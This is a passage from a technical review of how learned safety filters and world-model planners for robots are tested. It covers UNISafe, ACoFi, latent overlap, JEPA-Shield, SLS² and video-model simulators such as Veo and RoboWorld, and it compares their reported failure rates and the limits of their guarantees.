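In the Dubins car tests, the filter's accuracy depended heavily on this threshold. In one experiment the car had to stay out of two bands along the edges of the map, and the 1,000 training drives never entered them. Scored against the grid, UNISafe recognised 93 per cent of the safe states and 95 per cent of the lost ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43 per cent of the lost states. A variant that measured how familiar the predicted latent state was, ignoring the action that led there, recognised 56 per cent of the lost states. The variant did worse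 because a wrong prediction often lands in a familiar state, as with the imagined car's jump.

Seo and colleagues' robot-arm task, in which the arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, has no grid solution. Across 1,000 simulated starts, 41 per cent of runs failed without a filter, 30 per cent with LatentSafe and 20 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38 per cent of actions, against 7 per cent for LatentSafe, and 8 per cent of UNISafe's runs ended in neither success nor failure. They acknowledge that a model can also mispredict a familiar transition, and that UNISafe would not flag this error.

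### Adjusting the filter while the robot drives

UNISafe fixes its threshold before deployment. ACoFi, from Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjusts it at every step. Consecutive steps of a drive are not exchangeable, as ordinary conformal prediction requires. Adaptive conformal inference does without this assumption by correcting its own error rate as it goes:

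αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

The user chooses a target failure rate α and a step size λ. The method sets each bound so that a share αₜ of past errors exceeds it, then adjusts αₜ depending on whether the bound held. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, each failure lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the next bound, and each success raises αₜ by 0.01, so the two balance when one bound in five fails. After T steps, the share of failures is within (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ) of the target. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak for short tasks.

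ACoFi applies this to the safety value. At each step, it compares the value it predicted for the chosen action with the value it computes once the next image arrives. If the value often drops by more than predicted, the filter raises the minimum value an action needs to pass.

Huriot and colleagues tested the safety filter ACoFi on a Dubins car and on Safety-Gymnasium's CarGoal2, where the car used camera images instead of lidar. Over 25 episodes of 1,000 steps, the unfiltered policy averaged 287 unsafe steps and reached 5.9 targets per episode. A filter with a fixed threshold averaged 140 unsafe steps and 1.2 targets, and the most cautious version of ACoFi averaged 20 unsafe steps and 0.8 targets.

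A step counts as unsafe in these figures when the learned safety value falls below its limit, so the function being tested is also used to score the test. Huriot and colleagues do not report the simulator's true constraint cost. They assume that errors in the learned value correlate with changes in true safety. If the value is wrong about a vase, the car can hit it without the step being counted as unsafe.

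### A slippery patch that looks ordinary

Cao and Bansal (2026) tested that assumption in *When World Models Lie* by training a world model on 1,500 drives of a Dubins car and then adding a zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. In LatentSafe's set-up, the same increase in speed would widen the tightest turn from 80 to 120 centimetres, and the car would have to start turning 120 centimetres from the obstacle's centre instead of 102. A filter that used the old speed would react 18 centimetres too late.

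UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. The networks had all trained on the same drives, so they shared the same error. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Its value function had learned from the same faulty world model, so the two were consistent with each other even though both were wrong about the car.

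The world model's prediction error did respond. This is the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder computed from the next image, and it rose sharply in the zone. Cao and Bansal built a filter on it:

1. After each new image, the filter measures the prediction error and adds it to a list.
2. Adaptive conformal inference turns the list into a radius, up to a fixed cap.
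3. The world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to.
4. The filter searches within the radius around this prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is too low, the safe policy takes over.

The cap keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to any physical state. Early in a run, when the list is short, the filter uses the full cap, which makes it conservative.

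The formal guarantee is weak. With the simulation settings, it means that in 95 per cent of runs the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most 30 per cent of steps, plus the correction for short runs. With the settings for the physical robot, the figures are 75 per cent of runs and 45 per cent of steps. The guarantee also limits prediction errors rather than violations. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's interventions can break the assumption behind the guarantee if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres.

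They then simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, using a world model trained on 1,714 safe and 1,286 failed runs. When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters. They also disturbed the model by changing the length of its time step and feeding it images up to four steps old. Under these disturbances, the new filter had the highest success rate, while UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled the arm because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

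Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a physical Franka arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded action sequences through each filter, 20 that had failed and 20 that had succeeded in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed sequences. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi rarely prevented the failure, while UNISafe and the new filter usually did. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many sequences as the best of the other three.

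With 20 sequences per condition, a rescue rate of 50 per cent has a 95 per cent interval from about 30 to 70 per cent, so only large differences are informative. The replays also continued regardless of how the scene changed, which hid UNISafe's tendency to stall. The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but within the arm's 67-millisecond limit.

A filter of this kind can detect a slippery zone only after the car has entered it. If the zone in the car example began 1.1 metres from the obstacle's centre, a car heading for the centre would be unable to avoid a collision as soon as it entered the zone, before the model had made its first measurable error.

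### States that share a latent state

Prediction error can also miss hazards that depend on information the encoder discards, because the filter measures the error in the latent space. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. The pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so leaving out the cart's position doesn't make the latent predictions less accurate. Two runs started with the pole in the same position but the cart in different places. Their latent states and prediction errors were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No monitor that uses only the latent states and actions could have distinguished the two runs.

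They also trained 30 pairs of encoders that differed only in whether training required the latent state to preserve the cart's position. The requirement reduced the estimated variation in true safety among states with nearly the same latent state from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the centre of the track is 1 and its end is 0. The average prediction error was, if anything, slightly higher with the requirement, so choosing the encoder with the lowest prediction error would not have found the safer one.

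An encoder that merges safe and lost states also makes a filter too cautious, because a filter that rejects a lost state must reject every safe state with the same latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantified this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They grouped similar latent states and similar actions into cells and defined the overlap as the percentage of safe cases that are in a cell with a dangerous one. For example, if one cell has 90 safe and 10 dangerous cases and another has 100 safe cases and no dangerous ones, the overlap is 90/190, or 47 per cent.

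A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous case must reject every cell that contains one, along with all the safe cases there. It therefore rejects at least the overlap, which is the share of safe cases that lie in those cells. A filter that rejects only those cells rejects exactly that share.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal and one extra block is placed at random. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and speed. They put the same kind of small classifier on each design's latent state and set its threshold to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

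| | World model's own latent state | World model also trained on safety labels | Separate encoder trained on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, where the block was the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals and collided in 48 per cent of runs. With the separate encoder, it reached as many goals and collided far less often. The other two designs had fewer collisions, but mainly because the planner stopped before reaching the goal in more than 60 per cent of the runs where the goal was reachable.

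The third row shows that a filter can meet an average guarantee and still fail on one kind of danger. All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of dangerous actions overall, but the filter that used the world model's own latent state accepted 15 per cent of the dangerous actions where the block was the danger. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one.

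The world model was a JEPA, from a 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote. It was trained to predict the next latent state and to recover the action between two states, and neither task seems to have required it to keep track of the block. The encoder left out the block even though it was solid, unlike a painted circle. Adding safety labels to the training barely helped. A separate encoder can recover only what the camera shows. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that has to avoid overheating food but sees only colour images, which don't show temperature.

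The overlap is better for ranking latent states than for predicting a filter's behaviour. The trained classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than one would expect from the overlap, since they can make different decisions within a cell. Doubling the number of latent cells also lowered the overlap to about 85, 80 and 37 per cent. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, not on those a planner chooses.

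### Grading a planner before it fails

Where the safe set is known, a paired-candidate test can record a third outcome, in which the plan ends without a violation but in a lost state. The tester detects this by looking up V at the true state where each candidate plan ends. The eight-step planner in the car example would score perfectly on predicted cost, but many of its plans would end in lost states, which points to a horizon that is too short rather than a bad model.

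The safe set also shows when the decisive mistake happened. In the car example, the car passes the last point where it could turn to avoid the collision about ten steps before contact. A tester who replays plans only from the moments just before contact will find errors made after the collision was already unavoidable. The grid has to use the real dynamics, though. In the slippery zone, a grid solved at the training speed would mark some unsafe states as safe, as the filter did.

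Grids become too large for most robots because each added state variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 values per variable, the car needs a million points and a cart with a pole, which has four variables, needs 100 million. A grid may be just feasible for PointGoal1. Its circles do not move during an episode, so if the tester ignores the harmless vase, only the robot's position, heading and speeds matter, which is about six variables. With 5-centimetre spacing for position and 20 values for each of the other four variables, the grid has over half a billion points per layout. A grid is infeasible for PointGoal2, where the robot can push any of ten vases, each with its own position and speed.

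Beyond that size, a tester can learn V from the simulator's true state. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), this needs only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) extends this by training one network to choose safe actions against another that chooses harmful disturbances. But on the Dubins car, where the learned V could be checked against the grid, it was wrong for 2 per cent of states. The error for a robot arm is unknown. In the maze, the same classifier refused more safe actions when it read the full true state (26 per cent) than when it read the separate encoder's latent state (16 per cent), so a reference learned from the true state is not necessarily the best possible.

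Mootz and colleagues used a reference that takes less computation and works in any simulator that can run a backup manoeuvre. They labelled an action safe if the ball touched nothing during the action and the ten braking actions that followed. A safe label is reliable because the simulation includes a manoeuvre that avoids contact. A dangerous label means only that braking fails, since the ball might still have avoided contact by swerving.

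Replay from a saved state has the same asymmetry. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated runs, a robot arm reached between two standing blocks. LatentSafe judged failure unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. A tester could restore step 14 and try thousands of action sequences. Finding one that kept the blocks upright would prove LatentSafe wrong, but if all of them failed, the tester still could not be certain it was right.

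## How must a testbed change when the world model is trained on video?

The safe planners tested in Safety-Gymnasium all learned from a label for violations, either the simulator's constraint cost or a distance calculated from lidar. Planners that learn from video usually have no such label. They learn how images change when the robot acts, and they choose actions by comparing the predicted future with a picture of the goal. A simulator can record their violations as easily as any other planner's, but they predict no cost to compare with the record.

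### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA, Meta's joint-embedding model for video, learns by predicting a representation of the missing part of a clip from the visible part, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, adds actions in a second stage of training. Meta first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. It then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how each arm movement changes the representation.

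DINO-WM also has a frozen encoder, but that encoder learned from still images, and the predictor works on the features of separate image patches. *LeWorldModel* (2026) has no pretraining stage. Its encoder and dynamics learn together from recorded images and actions, by minimising

L = L_pred + λ L_SIG

L_pred is the squared error between the predicted and actual next latent state. L_SIG prevents collapse by pushing the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets the weight of L_SIG.

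All three models plan in the same way. The user supplies an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_g. The world model rolls out each candidate plan, and the planner scores it by how far its last predicted latent state ẑ_H is from the goal:

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

The cross-entropy method then searches for the plan with the lowest cost. Newer systems, including *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) and two safety planners discussed below, build on these models.

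Neither formula has a term for a constraint. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel et al., 2026) notes that LeWorldModel's objective contains no direct supervision from physical states or safety. If the wheeled robot's goal image shows it at the target, a plan that crosses a painted circle and a plan that goes round it can end in the same latent state and get the same score. With a short horizon, the plan through the circle scores better.

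Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, ran a planner of this kind on three simulated tasks, each with a constraint that the planner's cost function left out. The planner violated the constraint in every run on two of the tasks and in 46 per cent of runs on the third. It had made no predictions about the constraint, so these violations were not false-safe predictions.

### Four ways to attach a constraint cost

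The simplest addition is a probe, a small network that reads a physical quantity from the latent state. Kim and colleagues gave LeWorldModel a probe that predicts the smallest clearance to an obstacle, and penalised plans with a negative predicted clearance. In three simulated parking settings, the vehicle still had an unsafe episode in 36.5, 41.7 and 12.5 per cent of trials. Kim and colleagues blame errors in the imagined rollout, errors in the probe, and the penalty, which other terms in the planner's objective can outweigh. They do not measure how much each contributed. A tester could do so by replacing one part at a time with its true counterpart, as described earlier.

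Nath and colleagues trained a classifier on rendered images of sampled robot poses, using the simulator's rule to label each pose as violating or not. This gave them as many violations as they wanted without waiting for a robot to fail. They then used conformal prediction to set the classifier's threshold so that it would catch a chosen share of new violating images.

The classifier learns from encoded images, but the planner applies it to predicted latent states. These may differ, and the calibration does not cover that difference. The tasks were also easy to label from the robot's pose alone, because each forbidden region stayed in the same place. One classifier was a linear function of 12 numbers. Its success shows that the latent state encodes where the robot is, but not that it would encode an obstacle in a new place.

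In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user can also show the robot an image of an outcome to avoid, and a safety filter treats similar latent states as failures. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the constraint, so the filter does not need retraining when the user chooses a different image.

"Similar" is difficult to define here. An image of a car inside a forbidden area also shows the car's heading, and nothing in the image indicates whether position or heading matters. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained another network, the failure projector, to make similarity reflect the distance between car positions. They tested the filter on a Dubins car with 50 constraint images and compared it with the grid solution, as in the earlier tests on a known safe set. The filter rated 48 per cent of the lost states as safe without the projector and 8.2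 per cent with it. A filter trained on a single fixed constraint rated 4.1 per cent as safe.

The filter missed 8.2 per cent of lost states even though its threshold was meant to catch 99.5 per cent of states close to the constraint image. That target applies to the similarity measure and not to the value function learned from it, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume are small. The miss rate rose as the forbidden area shrank, to 11.1 per cent when the area's radius was 40 centimetres instead of 50, and to 14.5 per cent at 30 centimetres.

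Specifying a constraint with an image still requires labels. The projector learned from the car's true positions or, in a test on a physical arm, from the pixel positions of the objects on the table. The method also works only for images like those in the world model's training data, and that data excludes many hazards a user might want to add later.

**Geometry decoder.** Kim and colleagues applied the safety rule outside the latent space. One network converts the imagined latent states into the vehicle's predicted motion in metres and degrees. Another marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image. The planner then checks the predicted path against the marked areas with ordinary geometry.

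This method adds two errors, one in the motion and one in the map. It is probably the easiest method to test, because a simulator can check each output separately. If the predicted path is 10 centimetres off and the map omits the last 20 centimetres of a parked car, the tester sees both errors in centimetres instead of one wrong score. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still for the length of the plan, so it would fail if a pedestrian stepped out, even if both networks were perfect.

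### Constrained tests of latent planners

The planner in *Pixels to Proofs*, called SLS², allows for errors in the learned dynamics by planning a whole tube of possible futures:

1. Held-out recordings show how far the world model's one-step predictions are from the real next latent state. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a bound. For a plan of T steps with an allowed failure probability δ, each step gets a share δ/T, so a 10-step plan with δ = 0.1 needs a bound that holds 99 per cent of the time at each step.
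2. The planner optimises a plan together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it.
3. It calculates every latent state that the robot could reach if each error stayed within its bound. These states form the tube.
4. It accepts the plan only if the classifier rates the whole tube as safe and the tube stays close to the calibration data.

In Reacher, a two-joint arm must keep its second joint out of a range of angles. In Cube, a gripper must carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms must move a rope over a bump on the table. Nath and colleagues used 35 random combinations of start and goal for each task. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation.

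| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Same constraint, but no tube | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| LatentSafe filter | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Latent Policy Barrier, which favours states close to safe training data | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The tube accounted for most of the difference on Cube and Rope. Without it, the planner used the same world model and classifier but checked only a single predicted path. Reacher provides little evidence about the tube's effect, because the planner was safe there without it.

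The perfect scores come from few runs. With no violations in 35 runs, the true rate could still be about 8 per cent. For the two violations on Cube, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 19 per cent. Nath and colleagues also implemented the rival safety methods themselves. DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and PLDM, an earlier joint-embedding planner, appear only in the comparison without constraints, so the study reports no safety rates for them.

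The formal guarantee is weaker than the results. The robot is guaranteed to stay inside the tube only with a chosen probability, and Nath and colleagues calibrated the error bound at 0.1 for Reacher and Cube but 0.4 for Rope. If this is the allowed failure probability for a whole plan, the guarantee for Rope is only 60 per cent. The classifier's mistakes add to this risk. The rope's labels are also approximate, because the rule estimates the rope's lowest point from its height and width instead of checking for contact.

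JEPA-Shield uses a tube as well, but in physical space. From 1,000 held-out trajectories, it takes the largest motion error in each one, scaled by how large errors usually are at that point in the plan, and uses the 951st smallest as its bound. The planner then checks each candidate as follows:

1. Check that braking immediately keeps the vehicle safe everywhere in the tube.
2. Check the first action followed by braking, then the first two actions followed by braking, and so on.
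3. Stop at the first failure and keep the longest version that passed.

Kim and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic model of a real car park, which they reconstructed from video. Each setting had 96 parking problems, half forwards and half in reverse. The planner parked successfully in 84.4, 82.3 and 99.0 per cent of them, respectively. It never collided, left the permitted area or folded the trailer against the tractor.

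The full method had no violations in any of these three sets of 96 trials, 288 in total. Without the shield, 34.4 per cent of the tractor-trailer trials had unsafe episodes. Removing only the allowance for motion error made some episodes unsafe in the two simpler settings, which suggests that the allowance matters.

By the earlier calculation for clean records, 288 clean trials are consistent with a violation rate of about 1 per cent, and the 96 clean trials in any single setting are consistent with a rate of about 3 per cent. In 33 of the 288 trials, the vehicle stayed safe but did not park.

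Kim and colleagues' guarantee, which is separate from this record, gives a 95 per cent chance that one plan, executed without replanning, satisfies the constraints at checks 0.2 seconds apart. A vehicle at the top speed of 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres between checks. The guarantee covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map of unsafe areas. It also requires the planner's chosen plans to resemble the calibration plans, which came from expert or automatic controllers. An episode contains many plans, so the 95 per cent is not a rate per episode.

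### Which data should the world model learn from?

A probe can read only what the latent state contains, which depends on the training data. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) worked out when a joint-embedding model must recover the true variables behind its images, such as joint angles. LeJEPA, the training method they studied, pulls the latent states of related images together and keeps the overall distribution of latent states bell-shaped.

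Klindt and colleagues assume that the true variables follow a normal distribution and that each has a correlation of ρ between one image and the next. A latent feature that is a linear function of a variable then also has correlation ρ, while a squared feature has only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training favours features with the highest correlation, so the best latent state is a linear copy of the true variables, up to a rotation. They also prove the converse. Among worlds where the variables are independent and change by a steady process with added noise, only normally distributed variables give this guarantee.

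This is the theory behind the earlier result on the Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, where R² was 0.95 for evenly sampled poses and never above 0.5 for goal-directed data.

The 0.5 measures how well the joint angles explain the latent state, whereas a safety probe predicts the angles from the latent state. In that direction, the goal-directed data did better, with an R² of 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other at the best spacing between training images. But when the training pairs were adjacent frames, the R² was 0.71 for the first joint and −0.03 for the second, so a linear probe could not read the second angle at all and could not have checked a constraint on it.

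Nath and colleagues constrained that joint, trained their world model on expert episodes of the same Reacher task, and had no violations. Their model also learned from actions and predicted several steps ahead, and their classifier was not linear, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. Together they show that goal-directed data does not always make a constraint fail, and that a tester has to measure whether the constrained variable can be read from each model.

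Even a latent state that is a perfect linear copy of the true state would not supply the constraint. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the latent space gives the same result as planning in the true state space, provided that rotating the state leaves the cost unchanged. Distance to a goal image fits this condition because rotation preserves distances. A rule such as "keep the gripper below 9 centimetres" does not, because it depends on one particular direction, and finding that direction in the latent state requires labels.

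Klindt and colleagues recommend training data that resembles an even random walk. Such data is easy to produce for the encoder in a simulator, because the tester can place the robot in any pose and render it. Training the dynamics model still requires recordings of real movements, including skilled ones, because a robot moving at random will rarely grasp a cube or reverse a trailer into a bay. Exploring evenly also supplies images of constraint violations, which a cautious robot's recordings lack.

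Within days of that paper, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) published *stable-worldmodel*, a platform for testing how well such models perform when their environment changes. The earlier *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) had found that the PLDM and DINO-WM projects each wrote their own version of the same two-room environment, and that the two versions differed in 185 ways. The new platform provides shared environments and planners, and lets testers change colours, shapes, lighting, friction or mass without rewriting the task.

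On this benchmark, success at Push-T collapsed after a change of colour. According to Tech Times, adding distracting squares to the scene also sharply reduced success for every model tested. A model trained on evenly sampled robot poses can therefore still fail if all its images had the same background, so exploration has to cover a range of appearances as well as positions.

Neither paper tests whether uneven training data caused the brittleness. A tester could check this on the platform, which can collect data with a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture. They could train the same model on each dataset, attach the same probe, and compare the false-safe rates. I expect the mixture to do best, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

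### A specification for the testbed

The table lists seven requirements that follow from these results and the closest existing test for each.

| Requirement | Met so far? | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic images, with the true state hidden from the planner | Yes, in one setting | Kim and colleagues' reconstructed car park |
| Hazards absent from the training labels | Partly | Agrawal and colleagues' constraint images |
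| Saved states for replaying every candidate | Only for task costs | The frozen plans of Lu and colleagues |
| Changed cameras and lighting | Partly, for task success | Maes and colleagues' platform |
| Hazards hidden from the camera | No | None of these tests |
| Longer horizons | Partly | Kim and colleagues' parking tasks |
| Probes fitted and tested on separate scenes | Partly | Kim and colleagues' unseen parking layouts |

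The simulator should render images close to what a real camera would produce and keep the robot's true state hidden, using it only for scoring. Kim and colleagues' car park does both, but it does not show how much realism matters. Their planner did better there than in the plain setting, probably because the car park was smaller and needed different manoeuvres. Rendering the same layouts in both styles would separate the effect of appearance from that of geometry.

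The tester should leave at least one kind of hazard out of the labeled data used to fit the probe. If the probe learned from parked cars, the test could include a bollard. The simulator's rule must cover the bollard, or the comparison will miss it for the same reason it missed the power cable. Agrawal and colleagues came close to this test on a physical robot arm. They chose a forbidden region between those that three fixed filters had learned, and their filter detected it while the fixed ones did not. But the world model had already seen images of that region.

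The replay procedure described earlier also works for a video model. On Maes and colleagues' platform, every planner scores candidates through the world model's `get_cost` function, so this is a natural place to add the constraint cost and log it for every candidate. With a planner like JEPA-Shield, the tester also needs to log the original candidates, because the shield changes each one before scoring it. If the tester saves only the changed versions, the log contains only plans that the planner considered safe, and false-unsafe predictions are missing from it.

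Testing a model under changed lighting or camera positions takes little extra compute once the replays exist. Lighting does not affect physics, so each plan has the same true outcome however the tester renders the scene. With 100 saved states and ten lighting conditions, the tester renders 1,000 short image histories and scores the plans again, but doesn't have to execute them again. Any change in predicted cost must come from how the model processes the images. The same method works for camera changes.

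**Hidden hazards.** A testbed could hide a painted circle behind a box after the robot has seen the circle for a second or two. Current designs would probably fail this test. JEPA-Shield's map of unsafe areas uses only the current image, and its world model receives three images spanning 0.4 seconds. The classifier in *Pixels to Proofs* also uses only the part of the latent state that encodes a single image. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by filming from above, where nothing blocks the view of a parked car.

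Errors build up with distance, so a testbed should include tasks that take the whole horizon and score them step by step, as described earlier. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel reached image goals about 1 metre away in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, but goals 2.4 metres away in only 30 to 33 per cent and goals 4 metres away in at most 21 per cent. JEPA-Shield plans up to 6.4 seconds ahead and calibrates its error over the full plan, but Kim and colleagues do not report how often its predictions were wrong at each step.

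The planner must also be able to do the task. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel never parked successfully in the two plain settings, where the goals were at least 6.8 metres away, so a low violation rate there would mean as little as SafeDreamer's zero cost on the legged robots.

Like the reserved layouts described earlier, fitting and testing the probe in separate scenes can reveal whether it has learned to recognise a place instead of a hazard. Kim and colleagues excluded all 96 test problems in each setting from training, and these problems had new goals and new arrangements of parked vehicles. But their realistic setting is a single car park, so the probe had seen the same asphalt, markings and surroundings in training. A stricter test would fit the probe in several car parks and evaluate it in another, with the threshold and safety margin fixed beforehand.

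## Can a learned video model serve as the simulator?

Most of the tests described so far needed a simulator with hand-written physics and safety rules. For a robot that hangs towels or pours soup, such a simulator may not exist. Some researchers therefore replace the physics simulator with another learned model, which generates video of what the robot's cameras would show.

The test is a loop in which a policy receives an image and chooses an action, and the video model generates the next image from that action and the images so far. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (an AI system that answers questions about images) watches the video and scores the result. *WorldGym* (2025) was an early system of this kind. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video model, uses WorldGym's scoring method, in which a vision-language model judges each rollout five times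 and the majority decides.

*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a video model learns from recordings and can start from a photograph, while a physics simulator needs a digital copy of every object. The simulator's simplified physics also makes it poor at modeling soft things such as cloth. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), about 600 recorded episodes per task were enough to train the model, and one person could collect that many in roughly six hours.

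Constraint violations are harder to detect in a generated video. Safety-Gymnasium computes the constraint cost from the robot's position, but a generated video contains only pixels, so the judge has to find violations in the images and may miss many of them. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reruns WorldGym's tests with a judge that, as in WorldGym's released code, receives only frames 0, 20 and 40. A wheeled robot that entered a painted circle at frame 22 and left it at frame 38 would be outside the circle in all three frames.

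### Google DeepMind's Veo study

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used a learned video model to test eight versions of a robot policy (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*). The team trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, further on robot recordings to predict four camera views from the current images and a sequence of robot poses. The policies controlled a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

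The team also ran the policies on real robots, in more than 1,600 trials over the whole study. The video model ranked the eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then edited the starting images, adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to handle, and recreated the edited scenes physically. The video model correctly predicted that, of these changes, an unfamiliar object would hurt the strongest policy most. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so they were harder to tell apart in those scenes.

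The safety scenes used the same editing method. A language model kept only the scenes with a hazard and an ambiguity that neither the image nor the instruction could resolve alone. When a person's hand was near the target and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the generated video showed the gripper touching the hand. In another video, the robot was told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, and it closed the lid on the scissors. That instruction is harmless in itself, and only a rollout can show whether the robot moves the scissors first. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

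These examples don't show how often such cases occur. The team checked scenes in which the video showed harm, which can reveal false alarms. To find cases where the video wrongly showed a safe outcome, the team would also have had to rebuild a sample of the scenes that looked safe.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Studies of this kind usually report two numbers. If policy i has a real success rate xᵢ and a success rate yᵢ in the video, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the Pearson correlation is

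r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Adding the same amount to every yᵢ, or multiplying every yᵢ by the same positive number, does not change r.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures the cost of wrong rankings:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

where n is the number of policies and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the video puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 90, 60 and 50 per cent of real trials and in 70, 30 and 40 per cent of videos. The video swaps the last two, whose real rates differ by 0.1. They contribute 0.1 each and the best policy contributes 0, so the MMRV is 0.2/3, or about 0.07. For the strongest policy in the Veo study, compared across the different kinds of scene change, r was 0.86 and the MMRV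 0.06.

Neither number shows whether the rates themselves are right. In this invented example, all figures are percentages of runs:

| Policy | Real success | Success in video | Real violations | Violations in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10 | 2 |

The video model ranks the policies perfectly on both success and violations, with r = 1 and an MMRV of 0 for each, but it shows only a fifth of the violations. If the robot's owner accepts violations in at most 5 per cent of runs, B and C meet that limit in the video but not in reality.

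Most studies report only success, which is even weaker evidence about safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that even in a physics simulator, success rates tracked those of a real arm much more closely than violation rates did.

### RoboWorld, GigaWorld-1 and the risk profile

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It tested eight publicly available policies from RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials, and started each rollout from the first images of a real trial. The vision-language model GPT-4o scored each rollout after 30 seconds of generated video. Over 4,186 videos, the policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Eight policies is a small sample, but the 95 per cent interval still runs from about 0.94 to 0.998.

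The judge awarded 0 to 5 points for progress, so a policy that picked up the right object kept those points even if the object then vanished from the video. When Jeon and colleagues scored only success or failure, the rank correlation (the Pearson correlation of the two rankings) fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Tolerating the video model's errors helps with ranking but could be risky in a safety test. If the gripper passes through a cup, the judge has to decide whether the video model made a mistake or the real robot would have hit the cup.

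Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and six other places where trials are impractical. They found a correlation of 0.970 between the results in these videos and the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. The policies kept their order when the background changed, but this doesn't show that any of them would behave in a real mine as it did in the video.

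Wang, Syed and colleagues also found strong correlations. In three of their four tasks, policies scored slightly higher in the video than in reality, the opposite of the error in the Veo study, so the same correction won't work for every video model. They drew their starting positions from the video model's training distribution, which makes the test easier.

According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), agreement depends on the policies tested, and a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits errors in the model. A world-model planner that searches hundreds of action sequences is this kind of controller, but none of these three studies tested one.

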